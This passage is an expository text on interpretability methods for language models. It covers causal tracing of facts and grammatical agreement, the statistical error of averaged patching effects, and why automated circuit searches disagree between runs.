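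The pattern was different for grammar. To continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "are", the model has to match the verb to "authors". For this kind of agreement, the attention effect peaked at about layer 25 and the MLP effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. The early and late sites did not appear for agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the division of labour between MLPs and attention is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought, and that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The individual traces support the first conclusion. The grammar results also partly support Meng and colleagues' finding, because they show that neither the architecture nor the tracing method forces MLPs to come before attention. The order found for facts therefore reflects something about how the model handles facts, at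 least on average.

### How stable the result is

An average effect has two sources of random error, the choice of prompts and the choice of noise. With $n$ prompts and $k$ independent draws for each, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the effect between prompts and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation between draws on one prompt. Suppose these are 15 and 5 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.50 points with one draw each and 0.48 with ten, so the extra draws hardly matter. For a single prompt's map, ten draws cut the error from 5 points to 1.6. A researcher who wants to interpret individual traces therefore needs many draws and should report how much the effect varies between them.

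The highest value in a map of hundreds of cells is likely to be inflated by chance. Choosing the site on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another removes this bias.

Mehrafarin and colleagues report that patching can recover the right answer on 99.5% of problems in LLaMA, but they count a problem as recovered if any one of its patches works. Under this rule, even if each patch had only a 0.5% chance of success, 1,000 independent patches would recover a problem 99.3% of the time. The average success rates, which range from about 20% to 31% depending on layer depth, are more informative.

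Automated searches can also find different circuits on different runs. Chen and colleagues ran three search methods with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections in the name task, using damage alone led to more disagreements than using both damage and restoration, about 90 more with the least stable method and about 5 more with the most stable.

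In an OR circuit, either of two components is enough to produce the answer. A search that only damages components may keep just one of them, and the order of testing or the random starting point can decide which. A search that only restores components has the same problem with AND circuits, where both components are needed. If restoring A first changes nothing, the search leaves A restored but excludes it from the circuit. Restoring B then brings the answer back, so the search includes only B.
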